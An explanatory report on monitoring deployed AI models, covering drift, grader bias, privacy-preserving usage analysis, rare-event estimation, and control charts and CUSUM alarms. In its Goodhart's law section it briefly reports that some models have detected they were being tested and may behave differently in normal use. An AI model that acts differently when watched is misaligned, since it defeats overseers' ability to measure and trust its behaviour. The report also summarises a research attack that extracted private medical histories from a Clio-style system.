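# Continuous monitoring of deployed AI models and the triggers for deeper investigation

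## How monitoring differs from causal evaluation

Monitoring is the repeated measurement of an AI model after release to see whether it still behaves as expected. Companies log errors and response times, collect user ratings and run the same test questions every week. Monitoring can show that something has changed, but finding out why usually takes a separate causal evaluation, which estimates what difference one particular change made.

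Suppose a company runs an assistant built on a large language model. Each month the company calculates a satisfaction rate, the share of rated conversations that count as good. The rate falls from 86% in May to 78% in June.

At least six explanations could account for the drop in scores. The company may have given the model new weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it turns input into output. Someone may have edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each user's message. A fault in the hardware or software that serves the model may be garbling some answers. A marketing campaign may have brought in users who are harder to please, or existing users may be making harder requests. Or the company may have switched to a stricter grader (the person or model that scores the conversations), in which case the answers are as good as before. Going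 back to May's weights would help only if new weights caused the drop.

### The parts of a deployed system

Users deal with a whole deployed system, and the model is one part of it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and sorts what teams monitor into five layers. The preprocessing layer gathers, checks and reshapes data before it reaches the model. The inference layer turns the prepared data into an output, and includes the choice of model version. An agentic layer, present only where the model works through a task in several steps, handles planning, memory and the use of tools such as web search. These layers run on the serving infrastructure of processors, networks and storage, and the application sits on top, where people or other programs use the output.

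The weights sit in one of those layers. A good deal else can change while the model's name and weights stay exactly as they were:

- **System prompt.** An operator adds a line asking for shorter answers.
- **Tools and documents.** A search provider reorders its results, so different pages reach the model.
- **Filters.** Engineers tighten the classifier that blocks harmful requests, and it starts to block harmless ones too.
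- **Serving stack.** The company moves to other chips, stores numbers with fewer digits or routes requests differently.
- **Application.** A new version of the app cuts off the early part of long conversations before sending them on.

A company can also change a model's weights without changing its name. A fault in one layer of a system often shows up in another. If an assistant looks up documents before answering, a bad answer may come from a failed search or from poor use of a good one, and Naveed and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which without measuring the two steps separately. They found no source that covered the entire system.

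### The same request can produce different answers

Even if the company changes nothing, identical requests can get different replies. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token. In theory, identical requests should then get identical replies.

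A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He describes sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at this setting and getting 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

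The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many people are using the service, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. When the researchers rewrote the routines to remove the influence of batch size, all thousand answers matched. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds to finish a job that took the standard software 26.

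*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can noticeably change a model's responses. In models that reason at length before answering, a small early difference can grow into a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy. Moving to new chips therefore changes the deployed system, even though the weights stay the same. For the same reason, one answer that differs from last month's is very weak evidence on its own, so monitoring has to compare many answers from each period.

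### Two kinds of inquiry

People who run aid and public health programmes have long separated tracking a result from explaining it. The OECD published its first glossary on the subject in 2002, and the current one, OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), defines monitoring as "a continuing process that involves the systematic collection or collation of data". It defines evaluation as the "systematic and objective assessment" of an intervention's design, implementation and results. Evaluation therefore includes questions that aren't about causes, such as whether a programme was relevant or wasteful. The glossary uses a narrower term, impact evaluation, for a study that identifies causal effects. Causal evaluation of an AI system is the same kind of study, applied to a software change instead of an aid programme.

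The Ethiopian Ministry of Health's *Monitoring and evaluation overview* summarizes the difference for trainees: monitoring is continuous and describes what is happening, while evaluation is episodic and explains why.

| | Monitoring | Causal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the metric moved from its baseline (its earlier or expected value), and how far? | What difference did this particular change make? |
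| Frequency | Continuous or on a fixed schedule | Occasional, when someone has a reason to ask |
| Cost | Low per reading, once the logging exists | High per study |
| Data | Records from normal use, ratings, repeated tests | The same records, plus an estimate of what would have happened without the change |
| Conclusion it permits | "Satisfaction fell by eight points in June" | "The new system prompt lowered satisfaction by about so many points" |

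People can easily mistake a trend found by monitoring for evidence of its cause. Fertility in Indonesia fell by 22% between 1970 and 1980 and by another 25% between 1981 and 1990, while the government greatly increased spending on family planning. Many people concluded that the spending had caused the decline. The World Bank's 2011 handbook *Impact evaluation in practice* reports that researchers who tested this found only a moderate effect. Over the same period, the government had greatly expanded schooling for girls, and an oil boom had drawn educated women into paid work. Higher wages and women's empowerment explained 70% of the fall. The government then moved money from contraceptive subsidies to programmes that got more girls into school.

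An answer like that one, which gives each cause a share of the change, fits the glossary's definition of attribution as the step of assigning an observed change to a cause. An intervention may be one of several causes, so the evaluator has to work out how much of the result it accounts for.

Causal evaluations take design work, a suitable comparison and people's time, so no company will run one for every small change in a metric. To decide whether a programme warrants one, the World Bank advises asking how much money is at stake and how many people are affected, and then whether good evidence already exists. Monitoring takes less work because it mostly reuses records the service already produces. OECD guidance on results systems describes monitoring as a source of continuous information on the direction, pace and even size of a change, but not on why or how it is happening. The guidance treats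 evaluation as the way to answer the questions that monitoring raises.

Causal evaluation can also leave part of the cause unidentified. A careful study might show that the new system prompt lowered satisfaction without showing which sentence in the prompt was responsible.

### The counterfactual

If a new system prompt lowered satisfaction in June, then satisfaction that month would have been higher with the old prompt. What would have happened without the change under study is called the counterfactual.

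Give each conversation a score of 1 if the grader marks it as good and 0 if not. Write Y₁ for the score a June conversation gets with the change in place, and Y₀ for the score it would have got without the change. The effect of the change is the average difference between the two over all the June conversations:

effect = average of (Y₁ − Y₀)

Nobody can observe both scores for the same conversation, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient, Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With the new surgery she would have died after one, but her doctors can't find that out. AI engineers are somewhat better placed than doctors, because they can run a recorded request through the old version of the system and read the answer. But they can't rerun the user,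 who might have replied differently to a different answer and given the conversation a different rating.

A tempting shortcut is to let May stand in for the missing version of June. Adding and subtracting the missing figure shows what that assumes:

June with the change − May = (June with the change − June without it) + (June without it − May)

The left side is the difference the company observes, a fall of eight points. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the new prompt, and the second is the movement that would have occurred anyway. The observed difference equals the effect only if the second bracket is zero, which in practice means that nothing else relevant changed (or, less plausibly, that the other changes cancelled out exactly). If satisfaction would have fallen to 80% without the new prompt, the prompt accounts for two of the eight points.

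The error can go in either direction. The World Bank handbook gives the example of a scheme that lends farmers money for fertiliser. Yields rise from 1,000 kilograms of rice per hectare to 1,100, so a before-and-after comparison puts the effect of the loans at 100 kilograms. If there was a drought in the year the scheme began, yields would have fallen below 1,000 without the loans, and the true effect is larger than 100. If the weather improved instead, the true effect is smaller. Similarly, satisfaction could fall even though the model had improved, if requests got hard enough at the same time.

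The usual remedy is a comparison group that uses the assistant during the same June without the change. The World Bank sets three conditions for a valid comparison group. For the assistant, they mean that the two groups of users must be alike on average, that they would react to the change in the same way, and that no other change reaches only one of them. Letting users choose whether to try the new version breaks the first condition, since people who volunteer for new software probably differ from people who don't. Assigning users at random is the most reliable way to meet that condition.

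When a metric falls, the company wants to find the cause, but the formula estimates the effect of one named change. Investigators therefore have to break "why did satisfaction fall?" into narrower questions, such as "what did the new prompt do?" and "what did the new chips do?", and estimate each effect in turn. If the true cause is not among the changes they list, they will not find it this way, however careful their estimates are.

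### Drift

Some of the background movement comes from outside the company. Naveed and colleagues note that the data reaching a deployed system may change and, separately, that the relationships a model learned in training may stop holding.

Input drift is a change in the requests or data that reach the model. For example, an assistant used mostly for drafting emails over the summer might get many calculus homework questions when the school term begins. Its satisfaction rate may fall even though it handles both tasks as well as before, because it was always worse at calculus.

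Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Suppose a legislature raises the tax-free allowance in April. A user then asks the model what the allowance is, in the same words as a user in March, and gets the same figure, which is no longer correct.

If x is the input and y is the correct output, input drift changes P(x), how often each kind of input appears, while concept drift changes P(y | x), which output is correct for a given input. A team that tracks only the mix of incoming requests would notice the homework requests but could miss the tax change, because the questions look the same.

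### From software operations to language models

Monitoring of this kind grew out of ordinary software operations, where engineers tracked a service's availability, response time and error rate. According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, software developers were converging by 2008 on DevOps, a way of working that builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole process of writing and running software. MLOps later extended this approach to machine learning.

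Monitoring had to expand because learned systems can fail without producing an error. Naveed and colleagues explain that such a system can stay online and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse or less fair. Teams began to track the quality of incoming data, drift and predictive performance alongside the older measures. With language models, they also began to track the relevance, correctness and toxicity of free text. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, and teams need to check the steps as well as the result because an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. Firms now promote "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" as the next stages.

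The term "monitoring" has no settled meaning. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement after deployment, including evaluation, while the OECD treats monitoring and evaluation as separate activities. When a company says it monitors its models, readers need to check which meaning it intends.

There is little evidence that monitoring tools work. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 do not formally evaluate it and only nine test it on a live system. Naveed and colleagues also found that software now does most of the observing and detecting, while people still do most of the work of investigating what went wrong.

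## What routine monitoring measures and what it misses

Companies get most of their routine metrics from five kinds of data: operational measurements, user feedback, grader scores for sampled conversations, repeated runs of a fixed test set, and real-world outcomes that arrive later. Each leaves out something that matters to users.

There is no agreed list of what to measure. For their NIST study, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service runs consistently), human factors (how people interact with it), security (attacks and misuse), compliance (adherence to rules) and large-scale impacts (wide effects on society). Human factors took up a larger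 share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which could mean researchers have neglected the subject. Participants worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get.

### Operational measures

The easiest data to get comes from the servers, which can log how long each request took, whether it failed, how many tokens it used and what it cost. Software summarizes the logs in figures such as the share of requests that failed in the past hour. Naveed and colleagues found that operational performance is among the properties teams monitor most often.

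These figures don't measure whether an answer was right, and they can improve as quality falls. If an operator tells the assistant to keep its answers short, response times and costs will probably drop, but the answers may also become less useful.

Operational logs can also be hard to piece together because a single request may pass through a search tool, a filter and several servers, each with its own log. Workshop participants described this fragmentation as a barrier, and Naveed and colleagues recommend giving each request an identifier that stays with it through every component.

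### User ratings and complaints

Many assistants have a button for rating an answer, and the company reports the share of ratings that were positive. It can also count complaints per week or per thousand conversations.

Users who give feedback aren't a random sample. One workshop participant observed that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues add that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

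Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 conversations satisfied the user and 1,000 did not. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company receives 180 good ratings and 100 bad ones. It reports 64% satisfaction, although the true figure is 90%. If the company then makes the rating button more prominent and 4% of satisfied users respond, it receives 360 good ratings and the same 100 bad ones. The reported rate rises to 78%, although the answers are no better. Because response habits change with the app and the people who use it, the bias isn't constant, so the trend in ratings can also mislead.

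Ratings also depend on what users can judge. Someone who asks about the tax-free allowance and gets last year's figure may well rate the answer as good. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, is even harder to detect from ratings, because the user may like the answer precisely because it agrees with them.

### Graders applied to sampled conversations

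To avoid relying on volunteers, a company can draw a random sample of conversations and have a grader score each one against written criteria. The metric is the average score, or the share of conversations that pass. Human graders are slow and expensive, so companies often use a second language model. Naveed and colleagues found that this method is prominent in generative AI monitoring, but they warn that a model's scores only stand in for the judgement of users or experts. Researchers have done little to establish how closely the scores match those judgements.

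A change of grader can look exactly like a change in the model. Let p be the true share of good answers, a the probability that the grader passes a good answer, and b the probability that it passes a bad one. Then:

measured rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

The fall in the assistant's satisfaction rate from 86% in May to 78% in June could be due entirely to a stricter grader. Suppose 85% of the assistant's answers were good in both months. If May's grader passes 95% of good answers and 35% of bad ones, the company measures 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 86%. If June's grader passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the company measures 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%.

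The company can check for this by running June's grader over stored conversations from May. If those also score 78%, the new grader is enough to explain the drop. But someone has to know that the grader changed. A supplier may update the model behind it, or a colleague may reword the criteria without telling the people who read the dashboard.

Input drift can make a reliable grader unreliable even when the grader stays the same, because its error rates depend on what it grades. Anthropic (2026) met a similar problem when it let three outside research groups study how people use its model, Claude. The researchers wrote questions about the conversations, such as what type of guidance a person wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the study. They had first tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read themselves. Some questions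 that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

A grader can also miss problems if it sees too little of the conversation. OpenAI notes that signs a user may harm themselves or others can be subtle and spread across several messages. A grader that scores messages one at a time could pass every message.

### Fixed test sets

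A fixed test set keeps changes in users from affecting the comparison. The company runs the same tasks every week, marks the answers against a key or with a grader, and reports the share that pass. If a statistical test shows that the score has fallen by more than chance would explain, something in the system or the marking has probably changed.

A model's score on a test set applies only to the tasks in that set, and companies often choose hard ones. In an October 2025 addendum to its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI described new tests on mental health and on emotional reliance on the chatbot. It built the tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a 30% failure rate on such a test would not mean that 30% of users get bad answers.

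When a company chooses cases that a model failed before, the same model would probably score somewhat better on a second attempt, because its answers vary from run to run and some of the failures were due to chance. A company that compares the two runs could mistake this for progress.

Test sets also go out of date. If the answer key still contains last year's tax-free allowance, a model that gives the current figure loses a mark. OpenAI said its new tests might evolve. Revising the test set is the obvious remedy, but the new scores can't then be compared with earlier ones unless the company reruns the old version of the system on the new set.

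Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are pressured to improve it. A team that keeps adjusting the system prompt until the weekly score rises may have improved little besides the score. Rao and colleagues also report that some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in normal use.

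### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Later outcomes are often the most convincing evidence of whether a model's output was good. They show whether the code ran, the customer's problem stayed solved or the diagnosis proved correct. The company matches each outcome to the earlier output and calculates a success rate. Engineers call these confirmed outcomes "labels" or "ground truth".

Labels are often unavailable. Some take months to arrive, and others require an expert's time. Many requests to a language model, such as one for a tactful email, have no single correct answer to compare the output with. The company usually doesn't learn what the user did after the conversation ended.

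Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to tell whether the prediction was right. Suppose a hospital's model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the patient, who stays well. The record then shows a warning and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm even if the warning saved the patient's life. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

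In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report missing labels as a problem and eight offer a partial solution. Only two of the 94 sources monitor concept drift, probably in large part because labels are missing, and a team can't observe concept drift directly without knowing the correct outputs. Many teams track the mix of inputs or outputs instead, but this can miss a change like the new tax-free allowance.

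### Privacy and aggregate summaries

Reading the conversations would fill some of these gaps, but companies restrict who may read what because people tell assistants about their health, their money and their employers' business. Rao and colleagues note that the law may forbid a company from sharing logs containing personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

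Anthropic built a system called Clio to study usage without having analysts read conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring descriptions into clusters.
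3. The software discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Analysts see the clusters that remain, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the correct category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters.

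Those safeguards remove detail that an investigator may need. A cluster can show that many people ask for help with calculus, but not which line of a proof the model got wrong. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that privacy limits how much detail they can extract, and that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent. Errors in the categories are also hard to catch. In the 2026 pilot of the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, outside researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic says its own staff reduce such errors by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't do this because each round of results would have needed another privacy review.

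When Anthropic looks for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. Working this way, the company found a network of automated accounts generating keywords to push websites up search rankings. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a grader reviewing them one by one would have had nothing to flag.

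Clio's privacy protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private information, and they can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations and extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Imperial College London audited the data from Anthropic's pilot and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker with the access and motives they assume.

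A stronger guarantee costs more detail. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a similar system that satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence what a system publishes. Let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that differ by a single conversation, let M be the system, and let E be any set of possible outputs. The system must satisfy:

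Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's conversation, so it reveals very little about that conversation. To achieve this, the system adds random noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that then appear too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model gives each one up to five keywords from a preset list, which has about 200 entries in some versions. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation.

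The summary can't clearly show a new kind of fault if the keyword list has no word for it. The noise can also make an empty cluster look large enough to keep, in which case the system picks keywords at random and summarizes conversations that never took place.

### Estimating rare behaviour

Some of the behaviour that companies most want to catch is very rare, and summaries of large clusters are no help with it. Reading a random sample may not be much better. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 independent conversations and find no case of some harmful behaviour. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no case is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 30,000 times. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

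(1 − p)^30,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 30,000 = 1 in 10,000

The reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could still have 1,000 cases a day at that rate. The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognize every case they read and that the conversations are independent. If most of the conversations came from a few hundred heavy users who ask for similar things, the company would learn less from the sample than from the same number of independent conversations.

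Companies therefore use automatic classifiers to search all the traffic. Suppose the behaviour occurs in exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of cases while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behaviour absent | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

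Only 90 of about 1,090 flags, or 8%, are correct. The classifier is still useful, because reviewers can find 90 cases by reading about 1,090 conversations instead of nearly a million. But it flags conversations at about eleven times the true rate of the behaviour, so the company can't report the flag rate as the prevalence.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to trends. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12% adds about 200 flags per million conversations, slightly more than the 180 or so added when the behaviour itself becomes three times as common. A slight change in the classifier, or in the harmless requests it wrongly flags, can therefore affect the count more than a large change in the behaviour. OpenAI similarly warned in October 2025 that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can greatly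 affect the reported numbers.

Classifiers make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with scores from a Claude model that rated how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues treated the Claude scores as correct, so any errors in those scores affect the result.

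To estimate what a classifier misses, a company also has to check unflagged conversations. In the example above, ten cases remain among almost a million of these, so a reviewer sampling at random would read about 100,000 conversations for each missed case. Naveed and colleagues suggest prioritizing uncertain cases and those where different monitors disagree. This finds more errors for the same effort, but the company must then correct for the uneven sampling to calculate an overall rate.

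### Evidence that monitoring works

Companies have little research to help them choose among these methods. The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 37 academic sources and 57 from outside academic publishing, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. Most of the sources that present an approach or tool report no formal evaluation. Of the 33 that do, 24 report evaluations run offline or in controlled settings.

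The evidence is thinnest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 33 are tool websites. One vendor cites more than 4,000 teams as users, but that doesn't show that its product detects faults. When researchers ran evaluations, they mostly measured technical performance, such as accuracy or speed, and seldom checked whether monitoring helped operators or improved business results.

Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors by breaking systems on purpose. Engineers would corrupt some data, make a search tool return the wrong documents or degrade the model. They would then record whether the monitors detect the fault, how long detection takes and whether the monitors identify the component that was broken.

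## Telling a real change from noise

A weekly test score moves a little even when nothing in the system has changed, so a monitoring team has to know how much movement chance alone would produce. The usual measure is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. If a share p of n independent tasks pass:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for one run of 50 tasks and 1.8 for one run of 500. A three-point fall on the 50-task test is well within ordinary variation.

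Comparing two runs on different tasks is harder still, because both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single run, or 8.0 points for two runs of 50 tasks and 2.5 for two runs of 500. By convention, analysts call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which requires a difference of about 1.96 standard errors. A three-point fall between two runs of 500 tasks is therefore not significant.

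The formula also fails on small tests. If a model passes all 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the model might well fail the next task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are often much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends methods designed for small samples.

### Running the same tasks again

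The calculation above treats each run as a fresh random sample of tasks. With a fixed test set, the only noise from week to week is the randomness in the model's answers.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most of the variation came from differences between problems. The simple formula, applied to the pooled runs, gave error bars about twice the correct width for those 99 problems, but about half the correct width for predicting performance on new ones.

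If the assistant's weekly test behaved the same way, the standard error of the difference between two runs of the same 500 tasks would be about 1.3 points, and a three-point fall would stand out. With 50 tasks, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the same fall would look like chance. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature at 0.3 for most models, and a higher temperature would probably add noise.

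A team can detect smaller changes by comparing the two versions question by question and averaging several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a 164-question programming test on which a model scores about 50%. If an analyst treats the two scores as unrelated, they must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing question by question reduces that threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

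Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit from repetition, with even unlimited runs narrowing the median model's error bars by only 14%. But they were estimating how one model would do on new problems, where differences in difficulty are the main source of error. When a team compares two versions on the same questions, most of that error cancels out. The rest comes mainly from randomness in the answers, which repetition reduces.

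All of these calculations can go wrong if the tasks resemble one another. Suppose that each source, such as a template or a software project, supplies m tasks. The square of the standard error then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school maths problems generated from templates, for which ρ was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 points between samples. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, scores varied by 9.2 points, and error bars that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 51% of the time.

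Programming tasks were less alike. Scores varied by 7.1 points on 40 randomly chosen tasks and by 9.0 points on 40 tasks from two software projects. The same problem affects samples of conversations. If each user contributes ten conversations and the correlation ρ between conversations from the same user is only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 300 conversations carry about as much information as 158 independent ones.

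### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a measurement has moved too far. The chart plots the measurement over time, with a centre line at its normal average and a limit on each side, usually three standard errors away. A reading outside the limits triggers an alarm.

Suppose a grader scores 300 randomly chosen conversations a day, and 86% normally pass. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the limits are 80% and 92%. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives the chance of a false alarm as 0.27% per reading if the readings follow a normal distribution, or about one every 370 days. A sudden fall to 78% would usually trigger an alarm within a day or two.

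The three-error limit is a convention. NIST notes that the right setting depends on how much risk of a pointless search the managers will accept. The limit also works poorly for rare events. If a certain complaint arrives 0.8 times a day on average, the upper limit is 0.8 + 3√0.8 = 3.48, so four complaints in a day raise an alarm. That happens by chance about once every 110 days. Readings inside the limits can still form a suspicious pattern. If 25 readings in a row are above the centre line and the next five are below it, someone should find out why.

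Limits based only on sampling error will be too narrow if ordinary days differ from one another. For example, weekend users may ask for different things than weekday users do. The team can allow for this by measuring how much the metric varied over a long period when the system was working normally.

### Cumulative sums

A control chart judges each reading separately, so a small but lasting fall can stay inside the limits for weeks. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive readings:

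S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + d_t − k)

S_t is the running total on day t and starts at zero. The deterioration, d_t, is how many standard errors the day's reading is below the baseline. The constant k is the deterioration the team tolerates each day. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h. On normal days, subtracting k pulls the total back towards zero. After a lasting fall, d_t is usually larger than k, so the total climbs.

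In the example below the baseline is 86%, the standard error is 2 points, k is 0.5 and h is 5. The true pass rate falls to about 83% on day 4.

| Day | Pass rate | d_t | d_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 86% | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 82% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 83% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
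| 8 | 84% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 82% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No reading comes near the control chart's lower limit of 80%, but the CUSUM raises an alarm on the sixth day of the fall. The CUSUM total was last at zero on day 3, which suggests the change began around day 4. Dividing the final total by the six days since day 3 and adding k back gives an estimated fall of 6.0 / 6 + 0.5 = 1.5 standard errors, or three points.

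Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the fall the team most wants to catch, which gives the fastest average detection for a given rate of false alarms. A smaller k suits smaller falls but makes the chart slower to react to large ones. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the two charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. With one reading a day, the figures are in days:

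| Shift in the true average | Control chart, limits at 3 standard errors | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard errors | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard error | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard errors | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard errors | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 standard errors | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard error about four times as fast as the control chart and still gives fewer false alarms. The control chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both. The CUSUM column is for a chart that detects movement in either direction. A chart that detects only deterioration, like the one in the worked example, gives false alarms about half as often.

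After fixing a fault, engineers can start the total at h/2 instead of zero in case the repair did not work. This shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

The published figures assume independent, normally distributed readings and a known, stable baseline. AI agents that work together may not have such a baseline. According to *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), these agents drift naturally as they interact, which makes a fixed baseline useless. The paper proposes charts that adapt to the normal drift, but such charts can also adapt to a slow enough decline and fail to flag it.

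### Many metrics and repeated looks

A company that tracks many metrics will get false alarms even if each test works as intended. Suppose it tests 100 independent metrics every day at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, it should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms a day, and the chance of a day with none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the metrics are correlated, the average is still five, but the false alarms tend to arrive together, which can make them look more like a real change.

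Limits at three standard errors reduce the expected number of false alarms to 0.27 a day, or roughly one every four days. The company can instead divide the 5% by the number of metrics and test each at 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to about 5%, but each metric must move by about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96 to trigger an alarm, so the company will miss more small changes.

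Testing one metric repeatedly causes a similar problem. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated a stream of 100 observations whose true average never changed. They ran an ordinary 5% test on the first 20 observations, then on the first 21, and so on up to 100. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in about 23% of simulations. If each test had used a separate batch of data, the figure would have been 1 − 0.95^81, or 98.4%.

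The 5% guarantee applies to a single test whose timing is fixed in advance. A monitoring team checks the data repeatedly and stops at the first alarming result, so it needs a sequential test, which accounts for every check.

Ackerman and colleagues use a change-point model. After each new observation, the software tries every way of splitting the history into "before" and "after" and finds the split where the two parts differ most. It reports a change if that difference exceeds a limit, which rises as the history grows to keep the risk of a false alarm constant at each step. The split also gives an estimate of when the change happened.

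### A sequential test based on betting

A newer approach treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing important has changed. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, built a version that can also adjust for mild input drift. It works like this:

1. **Score some past cases.** The team keeps a set of n earlier cases with known correct outputs. Each gets a "strangeness" score, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the true value.
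2. **Rank each new case.** Once the correct output for a new case arrives, the software calculates its score and finds the share of all n + 1 scores that are at least as high, breaking ties at random. This share is the p-value. If nothing has changed, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A string of small p-values means that the model's errors have become unusually large.
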